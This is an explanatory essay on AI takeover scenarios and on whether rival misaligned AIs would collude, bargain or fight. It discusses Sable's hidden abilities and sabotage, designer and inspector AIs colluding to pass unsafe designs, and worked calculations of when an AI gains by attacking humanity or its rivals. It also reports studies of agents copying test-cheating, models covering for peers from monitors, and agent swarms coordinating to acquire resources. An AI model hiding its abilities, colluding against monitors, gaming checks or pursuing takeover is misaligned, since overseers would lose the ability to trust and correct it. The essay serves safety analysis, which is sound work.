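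Another answer on the site, about the setup of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists three other ways such a story could open. In the first, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a new kind of AI. In the second, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Either could give one developer a head start like Galvanic's. In the third, progress is gradual and ends with many AIs acting together. A single AI is therefore more realistic for some of these openings than for others.

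Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have thought Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Galvanic therefore uses AI supervisors and "honeypots", traps that tempt a model to misbehave where its makers can catch it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that real companies are less careful, because executives accept only precautions that don't slow them down.

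They add that the most reckless companies matter most, because a superintelligence will still be built if three responsible companies refuse and a fourth rushes ahead. This also makes Sable's task harder, since it gains little from stopping three competitors if a fourth gets through. But a reckless company may also be careless about security, and therefore easy to sabotage. Sable's worst opponent would be a laboratory that guarded its secrets closely and cared little about its next model's goals, and a military project in an arms race could be like that.

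Yudkowsky and Soares also chose to make Sable's expansion slow. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, but they explain on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site that they thought readers would find such a sudden jump implausible, even though real technology sometimes advances that way. They note that experts said in 2021 that AI would not master human language soon, and ChatGPT appeared the next year. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

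Showing that Sable's sabotage would fail therefore refutes only the slow version. But the fast version raises the problem that Sable spends three years trying to solve. If Galvanic ordered Sable to improve itself by ordinary training, the result might be a superintelligence with different goals. Humans would be in as much danger as before, but Sable would have lost to its own successor on the first day, so it would have a reason to do the training badly.

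### One mind or many copies

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a 40-minute video of the story through its project AI in Context. The video's web page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to the research behind the video and to several critics of the book. AI in Context says it changed the plot partly to save time and partly to make Sable more like existing AI systems.

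| | Book | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Vectors of numbers | Tokens, the pieces of text that current models use |
| Many chips at once | One mind across all of them | Many separate copies |
| Changing itself | Influences Galvanic's next round of training | Adjusts its own weights directly |

The book compares its Sable to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". This Sable can't easily disagree with itself, because its parts soon learn whatever one of them discovers. The separate copies in the video start with the same weights and presumably the same goals, but they have to communicate to act together. If some adjust their weights and others don't, their goals could diverge. A rival might also find it easier to deceive or capture one copy than to divide a single mind.

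Real AI agents provided some evidence on this in the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with Duncan Sabien for the book's first anniversary, describes swarms of agents that got loose at OpenAI and coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders, which looks more like a political movement than a single brain. This suggests that agents can act together without a shared mind, although these swarms never had to stay united against a capable rival for three years.

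AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario, without a major breakthrough. That would make a takeover attempt more likely but a single winner less likely. The book's Sable has an unusual design that competitors would need time to copy. If Sable were only a larger version of an ordinary model, its competitors would have very similar models, and some might be a few months from the same abilities.

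If the video's Sable can adjust its own weights and still want the same things, it also has less reason to wait three years before improving itself. Small adjustments may be safe when large ones are not, so it might still have to stop at some point. But the more it could improve itself, the less it would depend on sabotage.

### The proof that Sable kept to itself

On its first night, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. It keeps quiet because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". Some of that attention would come from competitors, who would learn that Galvanic's new methods worked and were worth copying. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had earlier described an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the same hypothesis.

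In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a real proof with help from the company's AI, Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

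An AI following Sable's strategy would have kept the proof secret, so the proof's publication is some evidence that Claude wasn't following that strategy. The evidence would be weak if everyone had expected the proof, because an AI hiding its abilities only has to seem about as capable as people already think it is. But few did. OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI would solve another, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Claude's success revealed more ability than most people expected, which is what Sable was trying to avoid. An AI could still show its skill at mathematics while hiding another ability that would worry people more.

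Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but might soon be enriched further by the same process (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks this is possible, but that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

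In the fictional part of Yudkowsky's own book, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis on the first night but still needs three years to improve itself. This does not contradict his warning, because Sable is waiting until it can make a successor that shares its goals. A company whose model can prove the Riemann hypothesis can start training a better one the next morning, whatever the current model would prefer.

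## Whether rival AIs would fight or make a deal

Clippy, Sable and OnionAI sabotage or destroy their rivals and never negotiate with them. Clymer's U3 doesn't bargain either. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, however, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and build a common successor. A leading AI has a reason to consider sharing power with a finished rival of equal ability, because that rival can fight back.

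### The coalition that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to share with one another but not with people. He argues this in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and writes that they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Each party to a deal needs some way to tell whether the others will keep it, and humans can't reliably work that out from a superintelligence's code.

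Point 35 is about plans to make AIs check one another. Suppose a company has one AI design molecular machines and another inspect the designs. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the inspector wants to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing what the inspector wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets its designs through. An inspector clever enough to verify the commitment will approve them. In a simpler version, the designer hides a new superintelligence inside the design, built so that the inspector can see it will divide the universe between the two AIs.

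Verification matters because each AI would do best by breaking its promise while the other kept its own. People in this position have to rely on reputation or the courts, but two AIs might examine each other's programs and confirm that each will cooperate if the other does.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) describes another route to a deal, in which the AIs never exchange a message. As the AIs get better at reasoning, they reason more alike, so each can predict the others from its own thinking. If it would honour a deal, it concludes that they would too. This requires an AI to choose as if its decision settled what the others decide, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. According to the essay, this route is plausible but unnecessary, because powerful parties can conspire simply by talking to each other more often than to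 anyone else. In its example, a tribesman offers to help one of two colonising nations against the other. The nations hate each other, but they meet constantly. One uses his offer as a threat in their negotiations, the other makes a better counter-offer, and they settle at the tribe's expense.

Colonial history is similar in some ways. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas between them. One participant in the online debate about AI coalitions imagined a Native American who plans to sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protects European states, a plan that would have failed disastrously. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the colonial powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part.

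The Europeans often broke their treaties, so a coalition against outsiders evidently doesn't need perfect verification. But they kept fighting each other, which sometimes helped weaker peoples. The Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence in the first half of the 18th century by staying neutral between Britain and France. It lost most of its leverage when France gave up nearly all its North American territory in 1763. A rivalry between AIs might likewise protect humans only while it lasted.

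Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, offered Yudkowsky a more hopeful comparison. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with one another far more than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together could not casually exterminate everyone else. Lawyers also need clients, whereas AIs with their own robots and power stations might not need people.

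### Many AIs as one winner

If such a coalition held together, "one AI wins" could be true even though many AIs took part. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, the AIs build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, then hand it all their resources. The successor would be a singleton, and humans would face one opponent, as they do in the story of Sable.

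However, a weighted sum may not give each member its share. Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each values the universe in proportion to the share used for its own product. A successor that maximizes the weighted sum will make only paperclips, because a unit of resources is worth 0.6 as paperclips and only 0.4 as staples. The staple AI would do better to insist on a fixed division, or on a lottery with a 40% chance of staples. The weights would produce a 60–40 split if each AI had diminishing returns such that every doubling of its share was worth the same to it.

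The AIs would also have to build the successor without any of them slipping in changes that favour its own goals. The essay says this would be difficult but predicts that superintelligences would succeed, since even humans sometimes agree on treaties, and cryptography might help. If the AIs instead kept separate forces and could leave the alliance, the world would still be multipolar, and one of them might later defeat the rest.

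### What each AI would accept

Suppose two AIs want the same resources, which are worth 1 in total to either of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. War would destroy a fifth of the resources, so the winner would get 0.8 and the loser nothing. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the first AI and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the second.

Both AIs would prefer any peaceful split that gives the first AI between 0.48 and 0.68 of the resources to war. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the share of the resources that war would destroy. If war destroyed only 2% of them, the range would shrink to between about 0.59 and 0.61. AIs that could defeat each other by seizing computers instead of wrecking them would therefore have less to gain from a deal.

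To make a deal, the two AIs must also roughly agree on who would win a war. Say a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the first AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the second puts its own at 0.6, they expect to get 0.56 and 0.48 of the original total by fighting. These shares add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by showing each other what they can do, but an AI that reveals a secret weapon gives its rival time to prepare for it.

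Now suppose the first AI expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3 next year, perhaps because the second is improving faster.

| | First AI's chance of winning | War is worth to the first | War is worth to the second | Shares for the first that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Next year | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

If the first AI waits, it may end up with only 0.24 of everything. The second AI could promise it half next year, which both would prefer to fighting today. But by then the second AI could get 0.56 from a war, so it would have no reason to keep its promise and settle for 0.5. It would willingly give up at most 0.44, less than the 0.48 the first AI can expect from fighting now. The first AI therefore attacks now unless the second can bind itself to its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

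A smaller change in strength need not lead to war. If the first AI's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, it might still get as much as 0.52 of the resources next year, so a good bargainer could wait rather than attack. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, attacking now beats the best deal available next year only if the chance of winning would fall by more than 0.25. If war destroys 2%, a fall of just over 0.02 is enough.

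The second AI could also hand over enough hardware in advance to keep the first AI's chance at 0.5. The first could then expect between 0.40 and 0.60 next year without having to trust the second. Or the two could immediately build a joint successor, which would leave no separate second AI to break the agreement. This is why so much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs being able to verify commitments.

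Humans can also affect the calculation. If a war between the AIs gave humans a 50% chance of regaining control, fighting would be worth only 0.24 to the first AI and 0.16 to the second, so both would accept any split that gave the first between 0.24 and 0.84. By making war riskier for the AIs, humans might push them into a deal with each other, unless humans offered one of the AIs something better.

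### Drexler's argument that collusion can fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that advanced AIs would not inevitably collude. He sees no need for great intelligence to take the form of a single agent. In his scheme, some AI systems compete to propose plans and others criticize the plans. Humans choose a plan, specialized agents carry it out in small steps, and other systems check the budget, the schedule and compliance with regulations.

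Some AI systems might want to deceive people, so Drexler lists conditions that would make it hard for them to conspire. There should be many systems, arranged so that any one of them can expose a plot by reporting it. They should have different training histories and conflicting jobs, communicate only through a few channels, and answer each question without remembering the last. He thinks developers already have ordinary reasons to work this way, because diverse critics catch more errors and fixed models give more consistent results.

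Having many critics helps only if they differ. If ten critics each have a 20% chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, there is about an 11% chance that nobody reports it. If they are copies that all decide alike, that chance is 80%.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would prevent collusion, so describing a badly arranged group that conspires doesn't refute him. He wants critics to give a general argument that every arrangement must fail, and he complained that he had never seen one.

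Yudkowsky replied that there is "a certain hubris" in expecting to make 20 much smarter entities betray one another when they would all do better by cooperating. He argued that cooperating would not take a brilliant trick, since each could consider the range of AIs it might be dealing with and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. He offered no proof and accepted that in some possible group of 20 superintelligences, one would betray the rest. He could also believe that fairly weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but he asked how anyone could use them to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later.

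Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky called weak could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. While people still controlled most physical resources, they could use these systems to build defences, and stronger AIs could then plan whatever they liked "but with limited effect". Yudkowsky would rather have a single AI that worked only on nanotechnology, with an alarm that went off if it started thinking about minds. He thought this would probably be fatal too, but less dangerous than AIs that spy on one another, since those have to think about deception all the time.

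Drexler's conditions seem achievable for question-answering systems that one careful organisation designs and runs, but they fit the rivals in a takeover story poorly. Nobody designed Clippy and LevAIthan as parts of one system, and nobody controls every channel between the products of competing companies. An escaped AI can also keep its own memory and choose whom it talks to.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's two points, McCluskey expected an outcome somewhere between easy collusion and lasting checks and balances. He agreed that AIs would probably cooperate better with each other than with people, because they could exchange richer information than words and negotiate within seconds. He compared humans to cats, which have trained people to feed them and take them to the vet but have no say in whether people spay them.

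However, McCluskey doubted that AIs of roughly human ability could merge their goals. Evolution selected people heavily for skill at understanding other people, whereas developers will probably select AIs for other abilities. Humans might therefore have some bargaining power for a while, though he couldn't say how long. He also pointed out that Drexler's precautions take effort, which typical developers won't make unless they are worried about collusion. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution with advice from superintelligent AIs.

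The delay McCluskey expects could make war between AIs more likely. If AIs learn to fight before they learn to make binding commitments, the first AI in the worked example can't rely on any promise, so it attacks. Rapid self-improvement makes this worse, because the chances of winning could change within weeks.

### Trust between AIs with different owners

AIs that belong to different companies or states may be unable to inspect each other. Their owners guard the weights, so an AI that wanted to show its weights to a rival would first have to steal them, as Sable does. Sharing them would give the rival a complete copy of the AI, including whatever had put it ahead. The rival would have to confirm that these were the weights in use and that no other version was waiting elsewhere. It would also have to understand them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own story, Sable needs three years to understand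 its own mind.

*AGI Ruin* doesn't require the AIs to inspect each other's code fully, since in point 35 they may reason about *probable* versions of it. How confident they need to be depends on what they could get by fighting, which in the example is 0.48 for the first AI and 0.32 for the second. Suppose they agree on shares of 0.58 and 0.42, and an AI gets nothing if the other betrays it. For the deal to be worth at least as much as fighting, the first must be at least 83% sure that the second will keep its word (0.48 ÷ 0.58), and the second must be at least 76% sure of the first (0.32 ÷ 0.42). Two AIs trained on similar data by similar methods might reach that level of trust sooner than two unrelated AIs.

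Rival AIs could reduce the need for trust if each kept enough power to punish a betrayal. Humans may have an advantage in making deals, because they have courts and are used to honouring contracts. AIs plotting to break the law can't ask a judge to enforce their agreement, so one of them might prefer to reveal the plot to humans in exchange for something it wants.

How much humans would have to offer an AI to expose a plot would depend on how the AI values resources. Suppose the plot has a 10% chance of success and would give the AI 32% of the resources, while humans offer it a guaranteed 1% to expose the plot. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, joining is worth 3.2% to it, more than the 1% offered, so it joins. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, the offer is worth 0.1 and joining about 0.057, so it exposes the plot. But humans might never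 make such an offer, and they might be unable to tell an honest informer from a lying one if every AI involved were much cleverer than they were.

Another critic of Yudkowsky expected AIs that partly share human goals to side with people and form the stronger alliance, as the democracies did in the Second World War. A commenter objected that the Soviet Union did most to win the war in Europe, so shared values can't explain the Allied victory. The example may fit Yudkowsky's view better, since states with conflicting aims joined forces against a common threat, as misaligned AIs could against humanity.

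### How current AI agents treat one another

Researchers can already observe whether AI agents join one another in breaking rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

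In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats (34%) still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

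When the cheat had no label, an early warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 54 out of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Drexler could find some support in these results. One violation spread through a team via a shared record, which is a reason to restrict communication. The reviewer didn't cover for the agents whose work it judged, even though it was the same model. A study described in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) is less reassuring, because some models protected other models. The study's lead author, the computer scientist Dawn Song, warned that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report its peer's failures. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the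 Constellation Institute, thought it more likely that models were "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better.

Vaid's agents copied cheats without bargaining. An agent that copied a cheat gave nothing in return and didn't have to trust anyone. They were all trying to get a solution accepted, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and shows other agents a method that works. The influence was also short-lived, whereas rival AIs would have to keep a bargain for years. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

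The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated more deliberately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated with one another. To gather information for the group, some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks.

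The software engineer Sean Goedecke had earlier seemed to find the opposite in OpenAI's agents. He quotes one deciding whether to answer a request: "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit." It then reasoned that the group might still find a method it could use if somebody had more time. Goedecke concludes that current models do not cooperate by default or treat other agents' tasks as their own. He notes that the agents also worried about an impostor among them. He expects future AIs to resemble the quarrelsome Greek gods more than parts of one mind, unless developers give every copy of a model a shared identity.

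One agent's reasoning is weak evidence about 1,200 agents, and some of them took risks for the group, which counts against Goedecke's conclusion. But those risks may not have been part of a deal either. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trained the model in groups and rewarded agents for choices that were worse for them but better for the group. *Liquid intelligence* (2026) proposes that agents don't firmly distinguish themselves from others, so one may treat another's message as part of its own work. Both are guesses, but if either is right, these agents were acting out of habit or confusion, and they might stop helping each other when their goals really conflicted.

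These agents also came from one company and were trying to beat the same automated grader, so they had nothing to divide, and a method that worked for one could help them all. A paperclip AI and a staple AI would have to agree on how to divide resources, and keep to the agreement after one of them became stronger. To test whether AIs would do this, researchers could give agents from different developers incompatible long-term goals and a limited resource, let them make promises to each other, and then make one powerful enough to break its promises.

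## Takeover attempts with several AIs still in contention

An AI that can't trust its rivals to keep a deal has to decide when to fight them. Most of the AIs in the stories so far can choose when to fight, because they were written with few or weak competitors. Sable gains three years through sabotage. If new AIs kept appearing faster than anyone could sabotage them, waiting would be dangerous, and some AIs might try to take over the world long before they had a good chance of succeeding.

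### The battle-royale argument

In a slow takeover story, an AI spends years gathering money, knowledge and helpers before it betrays its makers. The battle-royale argument, which takes its name from a fight that only one contestant survives, is that the AI won't have those years. It has three premises:

1. Most powerful AIs will pursue goals that conflict with one another, and will do so at any cost.
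2. Once one such AI exists, others will soon follow, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
3. The first ones won't be able to take over the world straight away.

If all three are true, every AI is a threat to every other, including later versions of itself. Suppose version alpha of a model wants red paperclips, and its makers then adjust the training so that version beta wants blue ones. If beta fills the universe with blue paperclips, alpha gets nothing. Beta will have fewer bugs, more training data and the company's newest ideas, so alpha's best chance is to act before beta is ready. An early test version has the least time, because its makers are certain to replace it.

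Each AI has to weigh its own growing strength against the growing number of rivals. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and would then have to fight all the other AIs on equal terms. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, it should wait. After about six and a half years, it is sure to defeat humanity, there are about 15 AIs, and its overall chance of taking over is almost 7%. Every further year of waiting reduces that chance by a third. A riskier plan could be better if it were quicker. For example, a plan with a 50% chance against humanity after three years, when there are only three or four AIs, would give it an overall chance of about 15%.

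If the two growth rates are swapped, the number of AIs doubles every year and the AI's chance against humanity grows by half. Its overall chance of success then falls by a quarter each year, so it does best to attack immediately, with a 1 in 100 chance. Oddly, this makes an AI that improves slowly more likely to attack at once than one that improves quickly.

Sabotage could make waiting worthwhile again. Suppose that after three years the AI cuts the growth in rivals to 20% a year, but halves its own chance against humanity in the process. Its overall chance drops to about 0.2% but eventually climbs to 2%, twice what it had at the start. If arranging the slowdown takes six years, its overall chance never gets back to 1%, even if the slowdown doesn't reduce its chance against humanity. One way to arrange the slowdown would be to provoke another AI into a moderately destructive attack, so that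 governments restrict new AIs but leave alone the ones that seem safe.

The first premise is too strong. An AI that would be content with one data centre has no reason to fight to the death over the universe. Even an AI that wants as much as possible may lose less to its successor than the paperclip example suggests. If alpha would get a tenth of what it wants in a world run by beta, and a failed attack would lead the makers to retrain beta with very different goals, then an attack with a 1% chance of success is a bad bet.

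The second premise fits the AI industry of 2026, in which several companies are close together and keep releasing new versions. But a new AI isn't always a new opponent, since a million copies with the same goal count as one contestant, and Sable turns a possible rival into an ally when it replaces the weights of Sable-mini. If each new AI needs an enormous data centre, there will also be few of them, and people will find them easier to watch. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, considered the opposite case, in which a small team or a single person can build a self-improving AI. Many could then appear in secret, and the leading AI couldn't disable the ones it didn't know about.

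The third premise matters most. If an AI can overpower everybody within a few months (Clippy takes a week), the AIs that would have arrived next year make no difference. The argument depends on world takeover being hard, and someone who expects a fast takeoff has no reason to accept that.

The arithmetic also assumes that an AI defeats humanity first and its rivals later. If an AI came close to having a weapon that could defeat both at once, it would become everyone's most urgent problem. Its rivals might then help humans stop it, as players of a board game gang up on whoever is about to win. Humans could survive several takeover attempts this way. But the AIs would be protecting themselves, so they would have no reason to stop an attack that harmed only humans.

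### Whether failed attempts would warn anyone

If many AIs attack too early, most will fail, some of them in public. People might see sabotaged laboratories, AIs that try to escape and AIs that inform on one another to win human trust. A long, quiet takeover while life carries on as normal would be unlikely.

How much this helps depends on what people learn from each failure. If 100 AIs each make one attempt, each with an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If every failure leads people to improve defences enough to halve the next AI's chance, the total risk stays below 2%, however many AIs try.

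People may not learn much from a failure that looks ridiculous. In 2023 somebody gave ChaosGPT, an AI agent built on GPT-4, the goal of destroying the world. It searched the web for nuclear weapons, got nowhere, and switched to collecting Twitter followers. The agent had no chance, so it was reasonable to laugh, but an early attempt by a more dangerous AI could look just as silly.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious, and it did not stop the race. But the agents in that attack were trying to pass a test, so the reaction is only a rough guide to how people would respond to an open attempt to seize power.

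People could also take a real warning seriously but draw the wrong conclusion. A company might blame one faulty model and rush to release a replacement, which would then compete for control itself. If another AI had staged the attack to slow its competitors down, new restrictions would help it succeed.

As a last resort, people could shut off all computers and electricity. Every AI would depend on them, so this would stop all the AIs at once. Humans lived without either for thousands of years, but never with a population of eight billion. Governments would probably hesitate to cut the power that hospitals and water systems need, and the delay would give the AIs more time to build their own power supply.

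### Stories with millions of AIs

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast a fast takeoff without sudden jumps. In it, people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AIs of nearly human ability. Several short scenarios, some drawing on conversations with Kokotajlo, describe what might happen next, and none ends with a single AI in charge.

| Scenario | AIs that act | Who ends up in control |
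|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | Millions of assistants | Humans, though they no longer understand how the AIs keep them safe |
| Alignment partly fails, with good luck | Many AIs with different values | AIs own most of the economy, and humans keep legal rights |
| The AIs agree to exclude humans | Several factions | The factions |
| Each company's model forms a faction | Perhaps three to ten | The factions, through treaties |
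| Countries keep adding AIs to compete | A growing number on each side | AIs, by degrees |

In the lucky version of partial failure, the AIs become richer than people but pursue their goals legally. They have so many different aims that they all find it useful to keep courts, property and some form of democracy. Humans live rather like Native Americans in the United States today, who lost the conflict but still have land and rights. Kokotajlo gave something like this about a 5% chance of working.

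A powerful group may respect a weaker one's rights out of conscience, because it would lose too much in a fight, or because it fears the precedent. AIs may have no conscience about humans, and they would lose less in a fight as they took over factories and armies. Fear of the precedent might protect people for longer. If a government took away one minority's rights, for example, other minorities would fear they might be next. But humans could be so obviously different from AIs that no AI would see their removal as a threat to itself.

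For this reason, humans would probably do better with many small factions than with a few large ones. If all copies of a company's model have the same values, each company's AIs could act as a single faction, and a handful of factions can manage their affairs by treaty, without courts or elections. If the AI that runs missile defences has different values from the one that runs factories, even though both began as the same model, there will be more factions and more need for general laws. Kokotajlo thought that deliberately making AIs' values more diverse might help a little, but he wasn't enthusiastic, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

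Having many AIs also makes an amnesty possible. A government or company could promise a reward, such as a million paperclips or a data centre with free electricity, to any misaligned AI that gave itself up. An AI that could hope only for a minor place in a faction might accept, though one that expected to rule the world would refuse. Researchers could then question the AI that surrendered and recall other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo worried mainly that the humans would break their promise.

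People may keep building AIs while their own position weakens because they fear losing to human rivals. In the colonial period, a local ruler who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his enemies would then turn to the French. Everyone could see that the Europeans were gaining power, but whichever side stopped first risked losing the war. The United States and China could give AIs important jobs for the same reason, and lose control without any AI rebelling.

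These scenarios depend on continuous progress, which keeps any single model from getting far ahead. The struggle between factions might last only three or four years, after which the AIs would be too powerful for human factions to matter.

### How likely a single winner is

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single winner is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. They call this the polarity problem. Their basic model has two AIs. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower, while the follower prepares a defence. There is a single winner if

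*attack time < defence time + lag*,

where the lag is how much later the follower begins. If the leader needs 30 days to prepare its attack, and the follower starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, the follower is safe on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes only 6 days and the follower starts 60 days later, the attack comes long before there is any defence.

The leader therefore wins whenever either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. For someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. This shows how strongly the answer depends on the lag, but they don't offer it as a forecast.

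They think both conditions for a single winner are fairly likely to hold. Their evidence on attack and defence comes from cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. With much more effort, the defender can find nearly all the flaws and may gain the advantage, but an AI with only a few days to prepare might not find that many.

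Wu expected defence to be quicker, because the follower needs only enough power to resist, while the leader needs enough to dominate. He also stressed the delay between a discovery and its use. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945. In the model, a long delay increases the attack time and helps the follower. Superintelligent AIs might shorten the delay a great deal, but the follower's defence would be faster too.

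The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, since both AIs go through one and it cancels out. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's claim that a lead is worth more if a takeoff speeds up near the end. The reason is that, in the basic model, an attack always succeeds unless the rival has completed its defence, in which case it always fails. A leader a thousand times as capable as its rival has no better chance of breaking a completed defence than one twice as capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if capability affected the odds of an attack succeeding.

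A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.3, and a failed attack at 0.1. It should attack if its chance of success is above 22%. If a failed attack led to its destruction, which it values at 0, it would need a chance above 30%. If a failed attack were no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success would justify attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They assume that the AIs won't bargain, because neither could trust the other to keep a deal.

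An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival that is secretly ahead might destroy it while it is still planning its own attack. Extra rivals also strengthen the case for defense, because each is another possible attacker and the leader has to defeat them all, just as OnionAI has to stop every laboratory.

In the battle-royale argument, by contrast, an AI attacks sooner when it has more rivals. The two arguments differ over whether an AI can make itself safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a completed defence stops every later attack, so an AI with many rivals can protect itself and then pursue other goals. In the battle royale, no defence lasts, and every newcomer makes the final fight harder to win. If defences worked for a while and then became obsolete, AIs might alternate between caution and panic as new models appeared.

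### Whether a balance would last

Several AIs could survive the first round of attacks and still end up with a single ruler. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a second technological transition might give one of several superintelligences a decisive advantage, or that they might unite by treaty. A balance with a 5% chance of collapsing each year is slightly more likely than not to collapse within 14 years. Wu claimed only that competition between AIs could be stable for a significant time.

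Bostrom gave multipolar outcomes little space in his book. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's instalment on the subject, warns that this probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus, and names Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that such outcomes are more likely.

Self-improvement may be too slow for any AI to pull far ahead of its rivals, which is one reason to expect a lasting balance. An AI with a six-month lead can finish only one round of training a successor before its rival begins if each round takes four months, but about 26 if each takes a week. Early in 2026, AI progress seemed to need ever more computing power and staff to keep the same pace, which suggested diminishing returns. METR later found that Anthropic had sped up mostly with help from AI, which makes that evidence less reassuring.

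Rivals can also unite against the leader. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a large empire has more cities, science and soldiers, so it grows faster and soon overwhelms its computer-controlled neighbours. When all the players are human, the others usually see this coming and form an alliance. Long games often settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. AIs that reached superintelligence within a few months of one another might also form alliances, if the leader couldn't hide its growth or complete its takeover before they noticed.

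Evolution is also evidence that competition can preserve variety. No organism has ever replaced all the others, partly because success creates new obstacles. A predator that gets very good at hunting soon has less to eat, and the surviving prey are the ones best at avoiding it. AIs might similarly keep one another in check if every strategy had a weakness that some rival could exploit.

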